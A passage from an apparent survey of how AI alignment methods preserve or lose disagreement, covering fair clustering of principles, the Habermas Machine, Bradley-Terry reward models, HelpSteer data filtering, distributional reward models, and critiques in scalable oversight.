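Even a published example of the rephrasing step leaves out one of the participant's requests. The participant asks for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful, but the model's list of principles doesn't include respect. This omission is probably harmless because many other people ask for respect, though it would matter more if nobody else had made the same request.

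For the general descriptions, the researchers use proportionally fair clustering to protect smaller groups. If a program sorts $n$ principles into $k$ groups, any $n/k$ principles that are similar enough should have a group of their own. The researchers chose the number of groups so that each should represent at least three principles. Three similar requests to respect religious customs could therefore form a group, even among hundreds of requests for accuracy. An ordinary method that minimizes the average distance within groups might merge them into a larger group. Proportionally fair clustering does not protect a view that appears only once or twice. It also counts principles rather than people, so someone who writes three similar principles has as much claim to a group as three people who write one each.

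The researchers do not use proportional clustering for annotators' reasons, because the prompts that annotators happened to see strongly influence which topics come up. For these comments, a language model tests whether each principle predicts people's choices between answers. The score is

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{comparisons where the principle is relevant} + 9}$$

A principle that is relevant to three comparisons and right about all of them scores 3/12, or 0.25. One that is relevant to 300 and right about 200 scores 200/309, or 0.65. Adding 9 to the denominator prevents a principle that was right a few times by luck from scoring high, but it also lowers the scores of principles about concerns that rarely come up, however serious they are.

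Principles from the general descriptions have no such test. The program gives priority to groups whose members are close together, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of consensus. But closeness measures how similar the principles are, not how many people support them. The program could therefore choose a small group that uses almost the same words over a large group that expresses a concern in many ways. The study's final list had only ten principles, five from each source, so a group that remained after clustering could still easily be left out.

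To evaluate this list, the researchers showed it to 51 people alongside another that a program had derived from preferences alone. Forty-one personally preferred the new list. However, the other list was mostly about style, with principles such as "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration", and many participants wanted rules on safety and fairness. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the new list represented minority views.

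Another 50 people rated individual principles, and those on the new list averaged 4.0 out of 5 for clarity. This doesn't show that the raters understood the principles in the same way. Two people could both find "Act impartially and without bias" clear and then disagree about which answer is biased. The researchers describe the lists as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify. Asking those people to apply each principle to a few difficult cases would show whether they interpret it the same way.

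### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024. Members of a group write their opinions on a question, and the system merges them into draft statements for the whole group. Members then criticize a draft, and the system revises it.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system chooses its drafts. A language model writes 16 statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the final statement.

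More than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Group members' positions also moved closer together. This shift is better evidence than the preference that the process settled some disagreements, because people with opposing views can like the same statement if it is vague enough.

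Tessler and colleagues also checked whether minorities influenced the statements. They split each group into a majority and a minority according to whether members initially agreed or disagreed with a position. They used embeddings to estimate how much each person's opinion contributed to the winning statement. On average, the minority's opinions noticeably influenced it.

There are two reasons for caution. An average can include groups whose minority had no influence. Embeddings also strongly reflect a text's topic, so a statement can score as similar to an opinion it rejects. It would be more direct to ask members of the minority whether the statement includes their objection.

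Zaghouani reviews several broader criticisms. Volpe argues that a system designed to maximize agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not think people should organize discussion to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, voting rule and goal already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that such systems can take the politics out of political questions. These critics could accept that participants liked the statements and still object that people also need to be able to see how the system used their contributions and to challenge the result.

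### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues focus on the voting rule, the Schulze method, which follows even a slight majority. They imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and a statement insulting a minority once. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and everyone regards the neutral summaries as interchangeable.

They propose a rule that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. Let $T$ be a group among $n$ participants. The group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it. That share must be greater than

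$$1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

For example, three people out of ten can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. Six people would have to share a preference for more than 40 percent. A minority of 2 percent could block the insult, because they prefer the other 99 percent of statements and a group that size needs to prefer more than 98 percent. Under this definition, a statement is common ground if no group can block it.

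When there are very many possible statements, Chooi and colleagues allow a small margin of error and show how to find a suitable statement from a sample. In simulations, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that were far from this standard. Language models that wrote their own common-ground statements did well, but less well when the researchers had not matched them to the population. ChatGPT supplied the voters' preferences, so the simulations do not show how real groups would react.

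The veto also depends on which statements the language model tends to write. If the model wrote insults half the time, a small minority could no longer block them, so participants would have to accept the choice of model as well as the voting rule. The veto doesn't protect people from vague statements either. A group has no reason to block "The city should treat drivers fairly" if its members assume "fairly" means what they want.

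### Reporting more than one view

A group statement can record disagreements as well as points everyone accepts. Zaghouani proposes that each statement include a line naming the value conflicts that remain, and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To trace someone's influence, the system would rewrite the statement without their contribution and look for changes. This would be more convincing than measuring similarity, although a language model may also change its wording by chance. Zaghouani also suggests a penalty for statements that omit important criticisms, but it relies on text similarity, so a statement that contradicted a criticism might escape it. The proposed design still needs testing.

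Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, likewise want summaries to report irreconcilable tensions as well as consensus. They argue that there is no single collective will for a program to discover, because the result always depends on the procedure. In their view, such summaries can help people understand one another and reconsider their opinions, but should not produce binding decisions. This restriction makes a vague statement much less dangerous, since people still have to argue about what to do. It also rules out feeding the statement directly into a system that must act on it.

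Another option is to publish several statements. Chooi and colleagues contrast their approach with generative social choice, a method by Fish and colleagues for finding a set of statements that represents different parts of a population. Suppose six people in a group of ten want to charge drivers to enter a city and four oppose it because poorer drivers would suffer. All ten could support a single statement that the city should reduce traffic fairly. Two statements, each published with its number of supporters, would preserve both the split and the objection.

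A set of statements can still hide disagreement among people on the same side. Two of the six supporters might want the charge only if the city first improves its buses, and whoever decides how many statements to publish also decides whether that condition appears.

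## What reward models learn from divided preferences and written reasons

A city can publish two statements about traffic charges with the number of people who support each, but a standard reward model gives each chatbot answer a single score, even when people have opposite preferences. Annotators' written reasons could preserve the disagreement that the score loses, but only if developers keep and use them.

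### One score, two camps

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends on the gap between their scores, $\Delta = r_A - r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that people choose A 88 percent of the time. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for soft labels, now with natural logarithms. If a share $p$ of all choices favor A, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$. That gives a gap of

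$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 60 percent of people favor A with a personal gap of +2, and 40 percent oppose it with a gap of −2. The first group chooses A 88.1 percent of the time and the second 11.9 percent. The overall rate of choosing A is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119, or about 0.576. The learned gap is therefore log(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31. A population in which everyone mildly prefers A, with a gap of 0.31, would produce the same result.

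| | Two opposed camps | One mild preference |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for A | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Learned gap | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Two different people make the same choice | 51% | 51% |
| One person makes the same choice twice | 79% | 51% |

The score shows that the vote was close but not why. Developers can tell the two populations apart only by comparing repeated choices from the same person, which they can't do if they pool everyone's choices. If they train on majority labels instead, the score no longer shows even that the vote was close, as with any hard target. In either case, further training pushes the chatbot toward A, which two people in five oppose.

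### Hidden context

An annotator's camp is hidden context, information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training on such data in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each answer beats each of the others.

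The loss function explains why. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the loss is lowest when every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of choices that favor $a$ over $b$. The right side is the Borda count, and an answer with a higher count must have a higher score.

A Borda count takes little account of how strongly people feel. Suppose the 40 percent who oppose A have a gap of −4 instead of −2. The average gap is now −0.4, so B is better on average. But A still gets the higher score, because people choose it 53.6 percent of the time. Stronger opposition can't lower that figure much, since someone who hates an answer can do no more than reject it every time.

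An answer's score also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, while 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always follows their ranking. A beats each rival 60 percent of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its win rates add up to 1.4. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. If annotators had never seen C, A would have won. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but its win depends on which answers the developers chose to compare.

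### Why annotators prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often real annotators disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, using two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated preferences from the differences between ratings.

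A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they had all chosen either a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were divided. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause. Many pairs had more than one.

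| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 356 or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | Different headings and lists in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Asked to act as a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
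| Factual or other errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | Simpler or more advanced accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements come from differing preferences rather than mistakes. The researchers judged the causes themselves, and the three who labeled the same pairs agreed only moderately (alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). An annotator's written reason could show whether the 356-word answer lost because of its length or its content.

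### Predicting a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote gave divided pairs gaps about as large as those for pairs on which people agreed. According to the formula for the learned gap, the gaps for divided pairs should be small. This may be because the model has to judge new pairs by their resemblance to old ones. If most annotators in the training data preferred detailed answers, a detailed answer may get a much higher score even on a question that divides people.

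Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a mean and a variance for each answer's score, so that a contested answer can have a wide distribution. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the probability that A wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a given point. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by four changes nothing. From the wins on a single pair, a researcher therefore cannot tell a small gap with little variation from a large gap with a lot.

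Zhang and colleagues' own version also uses ties and preference strength. It treats a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a larger difference of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant one. The following table applies those thresholds to two invented cases. In both, A has about a 73 percent chance of getting the higher score.

| Annotator's judgment | Mean gap 0.3, standard deviation 0.5 | Mean gap 1.2, standard deviation 2 |
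|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 44% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 20% |
| Tie | 60% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 5% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 9% |

The case with little variation is a near tie, while the other includes strong preferences on both sides. Ties and preference strengths distinguish the two cases, but the share of wins does not.

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same small language model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer annotators preferred, and how well it detected divided pairs. The detection measure is the probability that a divided pair is scored as more divided than a pair on which people agreed, so guessing would give 0.5.

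| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% / 68.3% | 0.458 / 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% / 67.8% | 0.438 / 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, wins only | 53.3% / 57.4% | 0.549 / 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 66.4% / 68.4% | 0.615 / 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | not tested / 65.9% | not tested / 0.648 |

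The richer labels made it possible to detect some division without losing accuracy, but detection was still weak.

Zhang and colleagues used the rating model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a test of chatbots. Among the 50 most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear requests. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, because a test that allows only one winner penalizes chatbots for taking the other defensible approach. Removing the prompts makes the test fairer, but it also removes the disagreement that the model detected.

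### More than one peak

A bell curve has only one peak. If half the annotators rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4, the best-fitting bell curve centers on 2, a rating that nobody gave.

*Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, proposes a more flexible method. An existing language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network then refines random noise step by step into a possible score. Running the network 32 times produces 32 scores, which can cluster around two or more values.

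The researchers compared these scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. For 24 percent of the answers, the helpfulness ratings included both low and high values. The average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gave every answer the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the new method beat the baseline on Wasserstein distance but did slightly worse on two other measures.

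Predictions had separate peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, predictions had separate peaks for 37.6 percent of answers whose human ratings were within one point of one another, and for 63.2 percent of answers with both low and high ratings. The method therefore responds to disagreement, but it also predicts separate clusters of ratings for many answers that people rated almost alike.

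The spread of scores can also reflect the model's own uncertainty. On math problems, the researchers had the model choose the best of several answers and set aside the 30 percent of choices that were least certain according to its scores. Accuracy was 57.0 percent on the rest, compared with 50.8 percent overall. Math problems have correct answers, so this spread probably came from difficulty in recognizing them, not from conflicting preferences. A developer who sees two peaks in the scores can't tell whether conflicting preferences or the model's uncertainty caused them.

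For ordinary training, the researchers average the 32 scores into one number. A chatbot trained with these averages did somewhat better on two standard tests than chatbots trained with older reward models, but averaging removes the peaks in the scores.

They also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average, which slightly improved the choice of answers on benchmarks. This penalizes disagreement. An answer rated 4, 4, 4 and 0 averages 3, and one rated 3, 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.75, but after the subtraction the first scores 2.3 and the second 2.6. A chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid answers that some people love and others hate. That may be sensible for medical advice, but not when someone asks for an unusual poem.

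### Answers that could both be right

Annotators who choose different answers may still accept each other's choices. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and the larger Malaysia was formed in 1963. Someone who chooses 1957 might also accept 1963, but a forced choice would record only a vote against 1963.

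Chua and colleagues therefore let participants accept any number of answers. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people. For 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. Choosing a single winner for those prompts would discard at least one answer that most of the judges accepted.

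The 79 percent figure may show only that people were fairly easy to please, because participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of the three answers would have won a majority on about 80 percent of prompts. With three judges per prompt, a majority can also be just two people.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct points of view. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted an answer with practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. Their reasons show that the second answer offered something the first did not.

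Choosing a winner can also exaggerate how far one answer leads. The answers in position A won 57 prompts, those in B won 36, and those in C won 14. But a majority accepted the A answer on 79 prompts, the B answer on 80, and the C answer on 73. Because 44 prompts had no unique winner, part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

A reward model wouldn't necessarily discard the runner-up in the same way, since it can give high scores to several answers. The runner-up is lost mainly in later training, which favors the highest-scoring answer. If annotators recorded which answers are acceptable separately from which one they prefer, developers could treat 1957 and 1963 as two good answers rather than a win and a loss.

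### The votes that HelpSteer leaves out

Developers often remove disputed comparisons before training begins. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a useful example because the company has published its rules in detail. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explain their choice. The scale had no zero, so annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

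The researchers kept the three most similar votes on each comparison. They removed the 10 percent of comparisons on which those votes were more than two points apart. They then averaged the votes on each remaining comparison and removed the 22 percent of these whose average rounded to zero. Together, the two steps removed about 30 percent of the comparisons.

| Original votes | Votes kept | Result |
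|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Removed, because the votes are four points apart |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Removed, because the average rounds to zero |
| −3, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Used as a slight preference for the second answer |

Under these rules, if three votes include both signs and are at most two points apart, they can only be a mixture of −1 and 1, so their average always rounds to zero. In every comparison used for training, the remaining annotators therefore preferred the same answer and differed only in how strongly, though the dataset's description doesn't mention this. Annotators who strongly preferred the other answer can be dropped with no sign of their disagreement left, as in the table's last row.

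The researchers report that agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after filtering. This rise was almost inevitable because the filters removed opposed votes. The researchers defend the filters by saying that unclear preferences may add noise to training, which is a fair reason if the aim is to predict clear preferences. But even a very flexible reward model cannot learn about opposed camps from data that contains no opposed votes.

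Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons in many languages and fields. They suggest that widely spread votes mean either the task was too subjective or annotators missed something important. They did not train reward models on comparisons whose votes average zero, but they included them in the release, so other researchers can still study those split votes.

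### What happened to the written reasons

HelpSteer2 annotators could write judgments in their comments that they could not give on the scale. Some wrote that the two answers were equally good. Others listed strengths and weaknesses without naming a winner. The researchers wanted comments that a program could read, so they removed the 7.6 percent that did not state which answer was better. This also removed the written evidence that some annotators had no real preference.

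They also prepared a set with one comment per comparison, chosen at random from annotators whose vote matched the overall result, so it excluded dissenters' reasons.

Wang and colleagues tested whether comments help by training language models to write a reason and then name the better answer. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons that each have an agreed winner.

| What the model learned to produce | Score |
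|---|---|
| One full comment per comparison, then the choice | 86.1 |
| Up to three full comments per comparison, then the choice | 88.1 |
| Only the choice | 90.0 |
| A numerical score (the best Bradley-Terry model) | 94.1 |

The model did better with comments from several people than with a comment from one, perhaps because the different comments showed different ways to reach a conclusion, but it did better still without any comments. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 comparisons and gave annotators little guidance on what to write. The test also couldn't give a model credit for representing a minority view, because every comparison had one correct winner.

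Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference wrote shorter reasons under stricter instructions. They were told to begin each comment by stating which answer was better and to avoid first-person phrases such as "I think that". An annotator who finds long lists tiring would have to write something like "The list is too long". That reads as a fact about the answer, so someone who likes long lists appears to be wrong.

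Wang and colleagues also trained a model to write a critique before scoring two answers. It started from a newer model already trained to reason, and was more accurate than their ordinary reward models. But training compared only its scores with the human ones, and did not assess its critique or use the annotators' own reasons. If people rated two answers 4 and 2 and the model gave 3 and 2, it lost one point. A model trained this way could match human ratings for reasons that none of the annotators had.

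### Learning to write critiques

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did use written comments as a training target in *HelpSteer3*, a related NVIDIA project. They asked annotators to write 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful an answer was, then trained one model to write similar comments and another to revise answers in response.

They again kept the three comments whose ratings were closest. They removed answers on which even those three differed too much, such as when one person called an answer "perfectly helpful" and another "slightly helpful". Their early checks had suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. They kept three comments instead of one because people with similar ratings often notice different problems. The method therefore preserves some variation among people who gave similar ratings, but removes large differences in overall judgment.

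More feedback can be lost when people edit the answers. Suppose one annotator wants a shorter explanation and another wants more examples. The editor, who may be able to satisfy only one of them, makes the edits and then summarizes them. The researchers had a language model compare each comment with that summary and removed comments that the summary did not address, so that the revising model would learn to follow all the feedback it received. If the editor only shortened the explanation, the request for more examples would be removed from the training data, and the editor would have settled the disagreement without any record of it.

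A model that writes critiques could in principle represent both the view that an answer needs more detail and the view that it needs less. If developers sampled ten critiques of the same answer, they might get some of each. The training data would have to include both kinds of comment, and someone would still have to decide which critique to follow.

### Giving the reward model a criterion

Text can also specify which standard a reward model should apply. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a model that scores text, images, video and other outputs according to a written criterion. Its training loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but the score $r(c, x, y)$ depends on the criterion $c$ as well as the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$.

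Written criteria can separate the two camps in the worked example by supplying the context that was hidden. Suppose the 60 percent want a full explanation, the 40 percent want a brief one, and each choice comes with the matching criterion. The model can then learn a gap of +2 for "explain fully" and −2 for "be brief", instead of a single gap of 0.31 for everyone.

GPT-4o, rather than annotators, wrote most of the criteria in Jin and colleagues' training data. For about 69,000 comparisons, it wrote a criterion that favored one of the two answers, and three other models checked that the criterion matched the choice. Training on these comparisons teaches the reward model to follow stated preferences, but it doesn't show which preferences people hold or how common they are.

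Three doctoral students wrote the criteria for the benchmark and used them to judge the answers. The researchers discarded 23 percent of the examples because the criteria were invalid, and then 15 percent because the three students had conflicting preferences. They applied these filters to the benchmark, not the training data. The students disagreed even when applying the same written criterion. A phrase such as "more natural" can leave as much room for interpretation as a broad principle does. Because the researchers removed the examples with conflicting preferences, the benchmark cannot test whether a reward model recognizes such cases.

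Someone must also choose the criterion when the system is in use. Users could choose it for their own conversations, but if a developer sets one criterion for all users, the other camp is overruled just as it would be under a majority vote.

### Condition, target or filter

Developers can thus condition the score on text, train a model to write critiques that match it, or use it to filter the data.

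| Use | What the text does | Can it keep two opposed views? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Tells the reward model which standard to apply | Yes, if both standards appear in training and someone chooses between them for each use |
| Target | Shows a model what a critique should contain | Yes, if opposed critiques stay in the data and developers collect several critiques per answer |
| Filter | Helps to decide which examples or comments to use | No, although the removed material can still exist elsewhere |

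Filtering can also happen during training. Suppose several model judges score a chatbot's answers against a rubric, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the judges disagree about an answer, the developer can set its reward to the average, so that training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the undisputed answers had rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the disputed answer would get 0.7.

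This keeps the chatbot from learning one judge's quirks, and it is a milder step than adopting the majority's view. But the chatbot learns nothing from the disputed answer, so its behavior in such cases depends more on its earlier training. Model judges trained on similar data may also all agree on an answer that divides the public, and the filter would then give that answer full weight in training.

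### Whether there is a preference to preserve

The main objection to preserving divided votes is that some of them don't express a preference. Annotators may choose between two unfamiliar answers only because the task requires it, and would choose differently on another day. If so, a model of each camp would reproduce noise, and NVIDIA would be right to filter it out.

The HelpSteer studies give this objection some support. In HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators who considered two answers tied were instructed to choose the shorter one, or to use their own judgment if the lengths were equal. Two annotators who were equally indifferent could therefore vote −1 and 1. The comments that called both answers equally good suggest this did happen. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one contractor also gave stronger preferences than those from another. The researchers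 suggest that contractor training may have contributed, although the two groups worked on different tasks. Written reasons do not settle the question, because people can fluently justify a choice they never made, as they did in Wu's experiment.

The objection is less convincing for strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences from their count of divided pairs, and more than a tenth of all pairs had significant preferences on both sides. Many of the causes of disagreement are also familiar differences in taste, such as how much detail people want. But even annotators with strong preferences may choose differently a second time, and neither dataset's figures show whether they would.

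Asking annotators to judge the same comparisons again would be the most direct test of whether a split vote reflects firm preferences or no preference. In the worked example, people in two groups with firm, opposing preferences repeat their choice 79 percent of the time, while people with no preference do so 50 percent of the time. A project could repeat a small sample of comparisons after a few weeks, with a "no preference" option and the answers in a new order. It could then drop the votes that change and keep the consistent minority votes.

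Such a test is possible only if the project kept the individual votes. The first public version of HelpSteer2 contained combined ratings and left out the examples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study those disagreements because the dataset's creators still had the individual ratings and helped release them.

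## Model judges and critiques in scalable oversight

Most people can compare two bean recipes in a minute, but few can compare two very long programs or two proofs in an unfamiliar field, so their votes on such answers are much less useful. Scalable oversight methods give the human overseer something easier to judge, such as a model's written critique of the answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Developers can also use a model as the judge instead of a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a source of training rewards for cases where human supervision is scarce or the supervisors are less capable than the system they supervise.

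An overseer who relies on a written critique also relies on the standards behind it. If people disagree about those standards, the critique may reflect only one view of them.

### From many judgments to one critique

Suppose ten annotators comment on a chatbot's medical advice. Six find it suitably cautious and four find it too vague to help anyone. A developer wants to train a critic model to write such comments about new advice.

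Disagreement can disappear when the developer prepares the training data. If the developer keeps only comments that match the majority, as NVIDIA did for one set of HelpSteer2 comments, the critic learns to praise caution and may never object to vagueness. The critic can learn to write both kinds of comment if the developer keeps all ten.

It can also disappear when the overseer reads only one critique. Even if the critic reproduces the 60–40 split, a single critique has only a 40 percent chance of raising the minority's objection. If the overseer reads $n$ independent critiques, and a share $m$ of annotators hold a view, the chance that at least one critique expresses it is

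$$1-(1-m)^n$$

Suppose a model samples ten critiques independently, and each is as likely to express a view as an annotator is to hold it. The chance that at least one critique expresses the view is then over 99 percent if four in ten annotators hold it, and 65 percent if one in ten do. But developers often have models produce their most likely output, and then all ten critiques could take the majority's side.

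### Proofs, bugs and values

One critique is enough when the overseer can check it against a fact. If a critic reports that a program crashes on an empty file, the overseer can run the program on one. If a critic objects to a step in a formal proof, a proof checker can verify whether the step is valid. People may disagree before they check, but at least one of them is wrong, and the critique helps correct the error.

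Debate usually rests on the same assumption. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The premise doesn't apply if both debaters describe the facts honestly and disagree only about what matters.

*SEQ@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models use feedback such as critiques. Each task has a verifier, a function that scores an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A model gets several attempts and receives feedback after each failure. On one set of domain-reasoning tasks, models solved at most about 14 percent with five independent attempts and up to 50 percent with five attempts that included feedback.

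Yen and colleagues use this method for computer programs and for medical answers that a model grades against a rubric. A score of 1 means that a program passed its tests or that a medical answer satisfied its rubric, including any criterion that other doctors would reject. Critics that had seen the rubric tended to help models fix far more of the failed requirements. This is useful if the rubric is right, but it also makes models better at satisfying a contested rubric.

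A single critique can contain both factual points and value judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed points from reviews of research papers. They agreed on whether a point was correct in 86 percent of cases, but on how significant it was in only 60 percent, partly because correctness had two options and significance had three. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about the same for both (0.28 and 0.31), probably because the scientists judged most points correct, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Another chance-corrected measure, less sensitive to such imbalances, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. An overseer may therefore be able to confirm every point in a critique without knowing whether the points justify rejecting the answer.

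### Three psychiatrists

Experts can also disagree about what makes an answer good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health topics such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

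The table shows two measures of reliability. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. Jafari and colleagues treat values below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
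| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors together | 0.269 | 0.147 |

Disagreement was greatest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and smallest for replies about ADHD, but the difference was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know.

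Experts A and C applied different standards when they rated boundaries. Expert C gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2.

C's stated rule closely matches C's ratings, which makes it more credible than most explanations, since people can invent reasons after the fact. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treat high scores on the harm factors as signs of greater harm. So it is unclear whether C, who gave the highest scores on those factors, considered the replies the most harmful or the least. No psychiatrist rated a reply twice, so the study doesn't measure how consistent each one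 was. All three had also trained in the United States.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would have settled the disagreement, because someone would have had to give up a defensible philosophy. More precise questions could still have narrowed it. Annotators would probably have agreed almost perfectly if asked whether the chatbot identifies itself as AI in its reply and whether it suggests professional help. Dropping the word "boundaries", as in Chalmers's test, would have separated these facts from the remaining dispute over whether a chatbot must always give the disclaimer.

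### What one critique would have shown

A hypothetical reply to someone with suicidal thoughts urges the person, in two formal sentences, to call a crisis line. It does not mention that an AI wrote it. The table gives invented critiques of this reply from critics trained on different experts' judgments.

| Training data | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | "Avoids harm and directs the user to urgent help." | Acceptable |
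| Expert B | "Safe, but so impersonal that the user may give up." | Needs revision |
| Expert C | "Fails to disclose that it is AI, and assumes the user can call." | Unacceptable |
| The average of all three | "Generally safe, but could be warmer and clearer about its limits." | Acceptable with small changes |

An overseer who read only A's critique could check it against the reply and find no mistake, but would not learn that another expert considered the reply unacceptable. Better writing would not help, because the critique is not badly written.

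The averaged critique mentions warmth and disclosure, but it presents C's requirement as a suggestion. Ratings of 4, 3 and 2 would show the overseer that the experts disagreed but not why, and their average of 3 would hide even the disagreement.

### Whether models predict human disagreement

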